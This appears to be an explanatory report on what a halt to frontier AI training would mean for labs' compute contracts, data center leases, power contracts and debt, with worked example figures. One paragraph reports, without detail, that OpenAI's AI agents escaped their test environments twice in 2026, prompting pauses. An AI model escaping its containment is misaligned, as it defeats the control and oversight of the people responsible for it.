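# Data center leases, power contracts and debt under a halt to AI training

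## What a training halt stops, and who is paid for frontier compute

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop them and are known in the field as labs. A lab needs an enormous amount of computing capacity and has to arrange for it years ahead. Each block of capacity requires a building, a power connection, many specialized chips and the loans that paid for them. Each has its own contract, and many of those contracts require payment whether or not anyone is training a model. This matters for any proposal to stop or slow frontier training, because if payments continue after training stops, a halt may cost more than it first appears to, and the companies that owe the money may press to end it early. Whether that argument holds depends on exactly what has stopped and who owes what to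 whom.

The chips in an AI data center do two main jobs, training and inference. During training, a model makes predictions about huge quantities of text and other data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make each prediction slightly less wrong. In the first stage, pretraining, the model picks up most of its general knowledge. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Inference is running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users.

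A training halt stops the training of new frontier models but lets existing models keep serving users. Data centers can keep running, because the halt removes one use of their chips and leaves the use that customers pay for. Training and serving are harder to separate in practice, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference to generate the model's attempts, and because labs use finished models for research into the next ones.

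### Kinds of halt

A lab that chooses to halt training will struggle to argue to its suppliers that events outside its control prevented it from paying. It would have at least the beginnings of that argument if a government ordered the halt.

The number of labs that stop also matters. Competitors will probably gladly take the spare chips of a single lab that stops. If all the labs stop, they all have spare chips at once, and demand remains only for inference or other kinds of computing.

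The length of the halt also matters. Few contracts expire or come up for renewal within six weeks. Over three years, chips age, loans mature, and buildings ordered before the halt may open without tenants.

Anthropic provides a real example of a short, voluntary halt. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend) and the security around its weights, which a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

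While Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model, customers kept access to the current Claude models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller-scale research inside the company also continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote that he expects this research to win back some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it (TechCrunch, relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). Beyond the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it began moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

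So this was a partial halt even within the one lab. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was describing a lab's place in the race and the model estimates the pace of capabilities while research continues.

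A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered, without offering evidence, whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on their later training stages, as it might have done anyway. If so, the delay idled few chips, and even if not, continuing research and inference will have used some of the capacity. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what a full halt would cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, ABC News reported, but this is also weak evidence, because one day's price has many causes and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

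OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after its AI agents escaped their test environments. The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. The second followed an escape on September 20. It was broader than a training halt because OpenAI also stopped all inference on its most capable models, according to a company safety lead quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

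The nearest thing to an ordered halt restricted the use of existing models rather than the development of new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply*, 2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). An order against service immediately cuts into the sales a company relies on to pay its bills, whereas a training halt leaves it with products to sell, at least until competitors overtake them.

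Longer and broader halts exist only as proposals. Amodei opposes a full stop. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and its sequel called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The sequel's proposals would still let the US government block the training of particular models, which amounts to an ordered halt for any lab that wants to train one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits that all developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version, in which labs refrain for at least a few months from training models that predict text better than today's. They think it would be good, but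 less good than other ways of slowing down. Lifland goes furthest, calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown.

| | Who decides | Labs covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses, 2026 | The lab | One | 11 days to two weeks |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026–27 | The lab | One | At least six weeks |
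| Blocking power in Amodei's proposed law | Government | Any lab whose model fails the test | Until safety catches up |
| Pachocki's common limits | The labs jointly | All that commit | Until a safety milestone |
| Lifland's international slowdown | Governments | All | Many years |

The halts that have actually happened all involved one lab and lasted weeks. The effects of a larger or longer halt have to be estimated from the contracts and from arithmetic.

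### Who pays whom

A lab gets its money from customers, who pay for inference, and from investors and lenders. It pays much of that money to cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity. These include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also have many other businesses, and specialists such as CoreWeave. The lab typically promises to spend a minimum amount over several years, and the cloud company promises to provide a set number of working chips from a set date.

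Some cloud companies own their data centers and others rent them. Landlords want long leases, often ten or fifteen years, which can be far longer than the cloud company's contract with the AI lab. They have usually borrowed to construct the building, and one with power and cooling for AI chips suits few other tenants.

An electric utility is in a similar position. A large AI campus can draw as much power as a city, and the utility may have to build substations, transmission lines and sometimes power plants to serve it. In return, the utility tends to ask for a minimum payment, which the customer owes even in months when the campus draws less power. The customer may be the cloud company or the landlord, depending on the lease. Either may also have promised to buy a power plant's output for years at agreed prices.

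The chip maker, most often Nvidia, gets paid around the time of delivery. After that it has little direct stake in whether those chips run, though it cares a great deal about the next order. The lender provides the money for the chips upfront, and the cloud company promises to repay it with interest on fixed dates. The lender commonly takes a claim on the chips and on the lab's promised payments as security.

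Most of the other payments therefore depend on the lab's. If the lab keeps paying the cloud company during a halt, the landlord, the utility and the lender can collect as before. If the lab stops paying, the cloud company still owes all three under separate contracts. Real deals are more complicated. Google designs chips, owns data centers, sells capacity and develops frontier models, so one company can fill several of these roles. Other deals add outside guarantors who promise to pay if the cloud company cannot.

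### An example campus

Actual contracts are mostly confidential, but a hypothetical case makes the sums easier to follow. In this case, one lab rents all of a campus with 1 gigawatt of power capacity from one cloud company. The cloud company rents the buildings and has borrowed $25 billion for chips at 8 percent interest, which it must repay in five equal yearly installments. All figures in the table are invented and deliberately round.

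| Payer | Recipient | Per year | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Cloud company | $12 billion | 5 years |
| Cloud company | Landlord | $2 billion | 15 years |
| Cloud company | Utility | $0.6 billion | While the site runs |
| Cloud company | Staff, repairs and other running costs | $0.4 billion | While the site runs |
| Cloud company | Lender | $6.3 billion | 5 years |

The loan payment of about 6.3 comes from the standard formula for a loan with equal installments, 25 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻⁵). The chip maker is not in the table because it has already been paid.

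The cloud company takes in $12 billion a year and pays out $9.3 billion, leaving $2.7 billion before tax. Rent and loan payments make up $8.3 billion of what it pays out, and neither falls when the chips sit idle. The lab's contract also ends before the lease does. Over five years, the lab pays $60 billion and the cloud company pays off its chip loan, but the company still owes $20 billion in rent over the following ten years, with no customer yet signed up to cover it.

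The example's scale is realistic, going by public figures from 2024 and 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, using 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Spread evenly, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, close to the example's $12 billion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 to $60 billion, of which roughly $35 billion went to Nvidia. At that price, a $25 billion loan would cover about 70 percent of the chips. The cloud company would have to find the other $10 billion or so itself and recover it from the yearly $2.7 billion.

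The rent figure is probably somewhat high. Galaxy Digital, which leases a Texas campus to CoreWeave, said in 2025 that it expected average revenue of more than $1 billion a year from the lease over fifteen years. That is about $1.9 billion a year per gigawatt of power delivered to the computing equipment, or about $1.3 billion per gigawatt of the site's total power capacity. American industrial customers paid an average of just over 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024. At that price, $0.6 billion buys about 84 percent of what a 1-gigawatt site could use running at full power all year.

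If the lab halts training on this campus for six weeks, the length of the minimum delay that Anthropic announced, it will owe the cloud company about $1.4 billion for those weeks. It would owe the same amount if it kept training, so the $1.4 billion is not by itself a cost of the halt.

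## Compute contracts that must be paid whether or not the capacity is used

The lab on the example campus owes $1.4 billion for six weeks without training because it signed a take-or-pay contract, which obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it goes unused. Gas producers have long sold on these terms for much the same reason as cloud companies. Both have to spend heavily on something that suits few other buyers, so they want a promise of payment before they build.

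Many compute contracts are a little more flexible. The lab pays for what it uses but promises to spend at least a set amount, the minimum spend, over a set period. If it spends less than that, it owes the difference, called a true-up.

Suppose the example campus worked this way, with a minimum of $10 billion a year, and training made up half of the lab's usual $12 billion of use.

| | Use | True-up | Lab pays |
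|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | $12 billion | None | $12 billion |
| Year with a six-week halt | $11.3 billion | None | $11.3 billion |
| Year-long halt | $6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |

The six-week halt saves the lab $0.7 billion because its use stays above the minimum. The year-long halt cuts use by $6 billion but the bill by only $2 billion. Under a plain take-or-pay contract, neither halt would save anything.

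The true-up depends heavily on how often the cloud company checks the lab's use against the minimum. If the minimum were $50 billion over five years instead of $10 billion every year, the lab could halt for a year and owe no true-up, because its use over the five years would still total $54 billion.

News reports often mix minimum payments with sums nobody has to pay. A spending cap, usually reported as "up to" some figure, is the most a lab could pay if all the capacity is delivered and the contract runs its full term. An option lets the lab buy more capacity on agreed terms but does not require it to, so a lab that halts training can let the option lapse. An announced intention may not be binding. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and two months later Nvidia warned investors that a final agreement might never follow.

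Outsiders may learn little about what a lab owes, even from a signed deal. When Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom in April, it gave the size as "multiple gigawatts" of capacity, starting in 2027. A month later, The Information reported that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google over five years (cited in Reuters, *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's October prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

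The $567 billion headline figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) can mislead because it combines $417 billion of signed commitments with the top of a $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for later capacity, whose price and delivery remain uncertain.

### Why payment starts with delivery

A lab that must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it usually still doesn't have to pay if the cloud company fails to deliver it. The cloud company normally starts billing for a block of capacity once the chips work and the lab can use them. It therefore bears the risk of late buildings, chips and power, which it can do more about than the lab can. Some customers pay part of the price earlier. CoreWeave told investors in its 2025 listing prospectus that customers typically paid 15 to 25 percent of a contract's value in advance.

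Before the lab pays anything, outside investors can lend against its promise to pay, according to Epoch AI, a research group. A contract that the lab could cancel at will would be much weaker support for such a loan.

Because capacity is delivered in stages, a lab's bill can also climb for years after it signs. Suppose the example campus opens in four equal blocks, three months apart, and each adds $3 billion a year to what the lab owes. The lab pays $7.5 billion in the first year and the full $12 billion in the second. A halt during the first year would therefore come before the bill reached its full amount.

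Labs accept these terms partly because they fear running short of capacity. Amodei said in December 2025 that a shortage could send customers to competitors, while too much capacity could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

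Flexible capacity also costs more. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on two items. The larger was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. So a lab that wants to be able to stop paying during a halt has to pay higher prices while it keeps running.

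### What Anthropic has promised

Few labs have disclosed much about their compute contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the fullest account. It is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. Anthropic updated the figures on November 2, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and again on November 10.

In the November 10 version, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

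| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The yearly bill thus rises by about two thirds after the first year, even if Anthropic signs no new contracts. If a halt began in 2028, Anthropic would face much larger payments than if one began now. The drop after 2030 is less informative, since a growing company will presumably sign new contracts before the old ones run out.

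The $900.9 billion includes payments for capacity that suppliers have yet to build and for facilities that have yet to open, so it is not a debt that Anthropic owes today. It excludes payments under agreements without a fixed value, which Anthropic estimated on November 2 at another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Those payments depend on how much capacity arrives, when, and on what commercial terms.

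Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $276 billion of the total in minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Zinner. The table also lists the SpaceXAI agreements, which work differently.

| Supplier | Sum | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's serious, unremedied breach |
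| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's serious, unremedied breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft's serious, unremedied breach, or block by block for undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice after an initial period |

Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the three minimums average roughly $34 billion a year. Actual payments probably start lower and rise as capacity arrives. Much of the rest of the $900.9 billion is for leases, including for chips from Broadcom.

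A lab has only narrow grounds for leaving a compute contract early, usually an "uncured material breach", which means that the supplier has failed in something important and has not fixed it in the time the contract allows. The supplier has not breached the contract if the lab decides to stop training or needs fewer chips, and the minimum payments are there to protect the supplier against such a fall in demand.

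Google's contract has a true-up. In Anthropic's words, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, adds that similar terms apply to Amazon. The true-ups are subject to adjustments and exceptions, according to Zinner, and some of these might help a lab that used less than it planned during a halt. The reported wording covers the whole period from April 2026 to July 2033, which leaves open whether Google checks for a shortfall every year or only at the end. As on the example campus, the timing of the check could decide whether a year-long halt triggers a true-up.

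The minimums have also grown quickly. In the draft that Reuters saw in late September, they were $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. By November 2, their total had risen by about $24 billion. A lab that may want to halt training can therefore save money by deciding before it signs the next amendment.

### The SpaceXAI agreements and their 90-day clause

Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, much more easily. It rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under two agreements, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. After that, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' written notice. The November 10 amendment kept the sums and the notice clause, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议*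 (2026).

The $120.5 billion is therefore a cap, and Anthropic could avoid most of it by giving notice. If it did so on the earliest dates, one agreement would end in early April and the other at the end of May. Counting from the start of December at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay for four to six months, or roughly $12 billion to $19 billion, depending on how the $3.1 billion is split between the two agreements.

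The notice period has stayed the same since June, but the earliest date for giving notice has moved later. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told regulators. In June, SpaceX described payments of $1.25 billion a month, with notice possible from about August and an exit by early November. By October, the monthly payment had more than doubled and the earliest exit had moved to April. If the companies keep amending the agreements in this way, a contract that looks short could bind Anthropic for years.

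The clause also lets SpaceXAI take its chips back. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceXAI develops its own frontier models, so if Anthropic halted alone, SpaceXAI might use the chips itself or rent them to a competitor. The chips might then be unavailable when Anthropic wanted to resume training.

If every lab halted, SpaceXAI would have less use for its computing capacity and fewer companies to rent it to. Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). After 90 days, SpaceX would bear the loss of that revenue, and Anthropic's exit would not lower the cost of owning the capacity.

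### The $213.8 billion that may never fall due

Suppliers other than SpaceXAI could also lose payments. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total on November 2, $213.8 billion came under agreements that had exercisable termination rights or that depended on conditions before they could begin. According to Radar Digital, these conditions can include the supplier raising money, securing a site or obtaining regulatory approval. If certain requirements are not met, the contract can end.

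That is about 24 percent of the total, but very little of it would make a halt easier in the near term. Such agreements covered only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months.

| | Total | Conditional or terminable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First twelve months | $69.8 billion | $4.3 billion | 6% |
| Later years | $825.6 billion | $209.5 billion | 25% |

This pattern is expected, because suppliers due to deliver in the coming year have mostly secured their sites and financing, so the conditions in their contracts have already been met. Suppliers with contracts for the 2030s may not yet have a building. Almost all payments due during a short halt would therefore be fixed, but a long halt would also cover later payments that might never become binding.

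The $4.3 billion may understate how much Anthropic could cancel in the first year. Anthropic could leave both SpaceXAI agreements by the end of May 2027, four months before the twelve-month period ends. Four months at SpaceXAI's full rate would cost $12.4 billion, so the $4.3 billion cannot include everything Anthropic could cancel there. Anthropic's total may count only the SpaceXAI payments it cannot avoid, or "exercisable" may exclude rights that open in January and March. In the second case, perhaps another $12 billion or more of the first year's bill is avoidable, though most of the bill would still be fixed.

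The earlier draft covered $518 billion of expected spending with six partners, and Anthropic described about 80 percent of that as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. That is close to the 76 percent implied in November, but the match is partly coincidence because the two totals cover different sets of contracts. Neither figure suggests that Anthropic could avoid more than about a quarter of the spending.

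### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale, but much less is public about how it could get out of them. Its largest known contract is with Oracle, for about $300 billion over about five years. The list below gives the main commitments as the companies announced them or the press reported them.

| Supplier | Sum | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not public |
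| Microsoft | $250 billion, announced October 2025 | Not public |
| Amazon | $38 billion, announced November 2025, plus a later $100 billion | Not public |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | CoreWeave describes its long-term contracts in general as take-or-pay |

The four total about $710 billion. The Decoder, which reported the $100 billion increase at Amazon, also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for roughly half of a $2 trillion backlog (business under contract but not yet delivered) at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

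Oracle's backlog implies that the company thinks OpenAI would face a substantial penalty for cancelling its contract. The backlog rose by $317 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, and the Wall Street Journal's reporting tied most of the increase to OpenAI. American accounting rules do not let a supplier include in its backlog sales that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. That penalty could still be much smaller than the full price of five years of payments. The backlog figure also gives no information about what happens if Oracle delivers late.

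OpenAI's own totals do not reliably show how much it must pay. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The figures cover different periods and are not directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was never a binding minimum. OpenAI could drop that part in a halt without paying anything, but outsiders cannot tell how large it is.

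### Three halts

A six-week halt is too short to use almost any of these exits. The SpaceXAI notice period alone is twice as long. Anthropic must pay about $8.2 billion in an average six weeks of the coming year, whether or not it trains anything. But a six-week dip in use probably triggers no true-up under a contract that runs for seven or ten years, because Anthropic has time to use more later. Its use may not fall at all if customers or smaller experiments take up the chips. Anthropic's delay to its next model is this sort of halt, and it should have changed the company's compute bill very little.

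A year-long halt is long enough for Anthropic to reduce its payments by using the notice clause. If it halted on January 1, 2027, and gave SpaceXAI notice on the earliest possible dates, it would avoid between $22 billion and $28 billion in payments by the end of the year. It would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of roughly $34 billion for an average year, and the leases would also remain.

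It is less clear whether Anthropic would want that saving, because it would give up chips that could serve customers, and it has told investors that the supply of compute will be the main limit on AI. It might prefer to keep renting from SpaceXAI and sell more inference. That works only if customers stay, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic cannot leave its compute contracts. If competitors kept training through the year and drew customers away, Anthropic's use could fall below its contractual minimums, and it would owe true-up payments. Customers would have less reason to switch in a halt that covered every lab.

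The outcome is hardest to predict when a halt begins before the cloud company has finished delivering. When two of the example campus's four blocks have opened, the lab is paying $6 billion a year. A halt at that point does not cancel the other two blocks. If they arrive on time, the lab's bill doubles to $12 billion a year during the halt, for chips it may not need. If the last block is six months late, the lab saves $1.5 billion. If that block never arrives and the lab can cancel it, the lab avoids paying $15 billion over five years.

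So the halted lab is better off if construction runs late, but the cloud company has a strong incentive to finish because it has rent and loan payments to meet. Delays are common enough for this difference to matter. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered capacity from Microsoft could be worth a lot in a halt, depending on how the contract defines "undelivered". Sean takes the right to cover any block that Microsoft has not yet delivered, which would let Anthropic halt training and cancel a block the week before it opened. Zinner describes it as covering capacity that Microsoft never delivered, which suggests that Anthropic could cancel only after Microsoft missed a deadline. The narrower reading seems more likely, since few suppliers would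 build capacity that a customer could cancel so late.

A contract that still depends on conditions might never take effect, even if no one cancels it. If a halt frightened lenders, a supplier that had yet to borrow for its building might fail to raise the money, and the lab's obligation would never begin. The lab could not count on this, because a supplier with enough cash of its own could still finish the building, deliver on the agreed date and bill the lab.

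## Data center leases and residual value guarantees

Under a data center lease, the landlord provides a building with power and cooling, and the tenant usually brings its own chips. Unlike a lab with a compute contract, the tenant has to pay rent even if the chips break down or never arrive.

Rent also doesn't depend on how much the tenant uses the building, so a lease has no equivalent of the true-up. Big cloud companies frequently sign triple-net leases, under which they pay property taxes, building insurance and maintenance on top of rent, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a law firm's guide for investors (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026). The tenant would still owe property tax and insurance on an idle building, so switching everything off would save little except electricity.

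Leases are long because buildings are expensive. Kohli and colleagues put the cost of a building for AI, without chips, at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, or $8 billion to $14 billion for a site the size of the example campus. At $2 billion a year in rent, the landlord needs four to seven years to recover that, before interest. A five-year lease, matched to the lab's contract, would bring in $10 billion, which could easily be less than the landlord's building and interest costs.

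AI is pushing American tenants toward leases shorter than the usual 10 to 15 years, according to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), from the rating agency Moody's. The main technical equipment in a data center lasts four to six years, so a tenant deciding whether to stay is also deciding whether to buy new chips, and it would rather not commit a decade ahead. Landlords who accept a short lease usually want a guarantee in exchange.

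### Signed leases that have not begun

For accounting purposes, a lease begins on the day the landlord makes the building available to the tenant. For example, a lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 begins in 2029 (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*). The tenant normally pays no rent before then.

American accounting rules keep such a lease off the tenant's balance sheet until it begins, because the tenant has not yet received anything to owe money for. Until then, companies disclose the future payments in a footnote. Moody's analyst David Gonzales, quoted in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026), described the liability as "yet to be on the balance sheet". In his view, it will appear there once the companies get their buildings, and they have not avoided it by clever structuring.

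The footnote adds up the lease payments without discounting them to present value, so its total is larger than the debt later recorded on the balance sheet. The example campus's lease would appear as $30 billion in the footnote and, discounted at 8 percent, as about $17 billion on the balance sheet.

Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The count covers all kinds of leases, though data centers account for most of the growth. Sean added up the leases not yet begun in the five companies' latest filings as of November 22, 2026, and got about $1.3 trillion, roughly double the total from less than a year earlier.

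Microsoft had the largest share at the end of June, with $329.1 billion, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*. Meta had $182.9 billion at the end of March, according to The Business Times' *Meta, Microsoft lead US$850 billion boom in data centre leases* (2026). Meta signed another $68 billion in July, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026).

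Anthropic, which is far smaller than either, had almost as much as Microsoft in leases that had not begun. It had signed $321.4 billion of these leases by the end of June, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The $321.4 billion probably includes leases of chips as well as buildings.

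| Tenant | Signed but not begun | Expected start | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | July 2026 to June 2033 | 1 to 20 years |
| Anthropic | $321.4 billion | 2026 to 2028 | 5 years for some chips, 20 for some sites |
| Oracle | $260 billion | June 2026 to May 2029 | 15 to 19 years |

A halt that began now would therefore come before rent started on most of these buildings, but tenants have already signed the leases and will owe rent as landlords finish construction. Some of Microsoft's leases remain subject to contractual conditions, according to BTW Media's *Microsoft $329.1bn uncommenced datacentre leases*, so a few may never take effect.

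Anthropic has kept more flexibility over what goes inside the buildings. Its prospectus describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). If a halt came after Anthropic had committed to a building but not yet to the chips, it would still owe the rent but could put off the larger expense of the chips.

### When the lease outlasts the customer

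When the lab's contract on the example campus ends, the cloud company has paid off its chips but still owes $20 billion in rent. How much it needs from a new customer depends mostly on whether it has to buy new chips.

| Cost per year | Years 1 to 5 | Year 6, old chips | Year 6, new chips | Year 6, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Electricity and running costs | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Some |
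| Chip loan | $6.3 billion | None | $6.3 billion | None |
| Income needed to break even | $9.3 billion | $3 billion | $9.3 billion | More than $2 billion |

If customers still want the old chips, the cloud company can charge a quarter of what the lab paid and break even. Otherwise, it has to borrow another $25 billion or leave the building empty. The building may also need new power and cooling equipment for later chips, and Kohli and colleagues warn that tenants may prefer to move to a newer one.

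How much a halt costs the cloud company therefore depends heavily on when it happens. A one-year halt in year two costs the company nothing if the lab keeps paying. If the same halt falls at the end of year five, the lab may decline to renew, and the cloud company then has to find another customer to cover the rent while the lab, its best customer, isn't training models.

At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not begun, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to a filing quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. That was 148 percent more than three months earlier. 中财网 reported that the figure was $260 billion by August 2026. The leases will outlast Oracle's roughly five-year contract with OpenAI by ten years or more unless OpenAI renews.

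If rents are level and each lease starts at the same time as a five-year customer contract, roughly $173 billion to $192 billion of the $260 billion falls due after the customer contracts end. Oracle will probably not depend on OpenAI for all of this, because the total rent of $14 billion to $17 billion a year would pay for about 7 to 9 gigawatts at the example campus's price, and OpenAI's contract covers 4.5. Oracle has warned investors that its leases may not match its customers' contracts, and that it could come under pressure if customers do not renew.

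In September 2025 Oracle forecast that its cloud infrastructure business would bring in $144 billion a year by fiscal 2030, about ten times the rent. But Oracle also has to pay for chips out of that revenue, and the forecast depends on customers continuing to buy. A long halt might greatly reduce the revenue but would not change the rent.

So far, landlords and tenants have had little trouble filling space that others gave up. The newsletter datacenterrichness puts vacancy in large data centers at about 1 percent, and its author recalls several cases in which a tenant backed out of a big deal and others quickly took the capacity. This is good evidence for what would happen if one lab halted, but much weaker evidence for a halt at every lab, because the companies that took the spare space were mostly expanding.

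### What Meta owes if it leaves Hyperion

Meta's deal for Hyperion, a data center campus it is developing in Louisiana, combines a short lease with a large guarantee. Meta announced the deal in October 2025 (Meta 2025). A joint venture will own the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital will own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta will own 20 percent. The owners will spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. Meta's share of that spending is about $5.4 billion. Meta will then rent the whole campus from the venture.

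Meta has committed to only the first four years of the leases, which begin in 2029. Rent for those years comes to about $12.3 billion, according to Meta's filings, as quoted by Moody's. Meta can renew the leases for up to 20 years in total.

Four years of rent would cover less than half of what the campus costs to build, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed threshold. The thresholds for all the properties start at a total of about $28 billion, slightly more than the construction cost, and fall over time.

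Suppose that by 2033, when the first four years end, the total threshold has fallen to $24 billion and Meta decides to leave the whole campus. (The $24 billion figure and the campus values below are invented.)

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Guarantee payment | Four years' rent plus payment |
|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | None | $12.3 billion |
| $16 billion | $8 billion | $20.3 billion |
| $6 billion | $18 billion | $30.3 billion |

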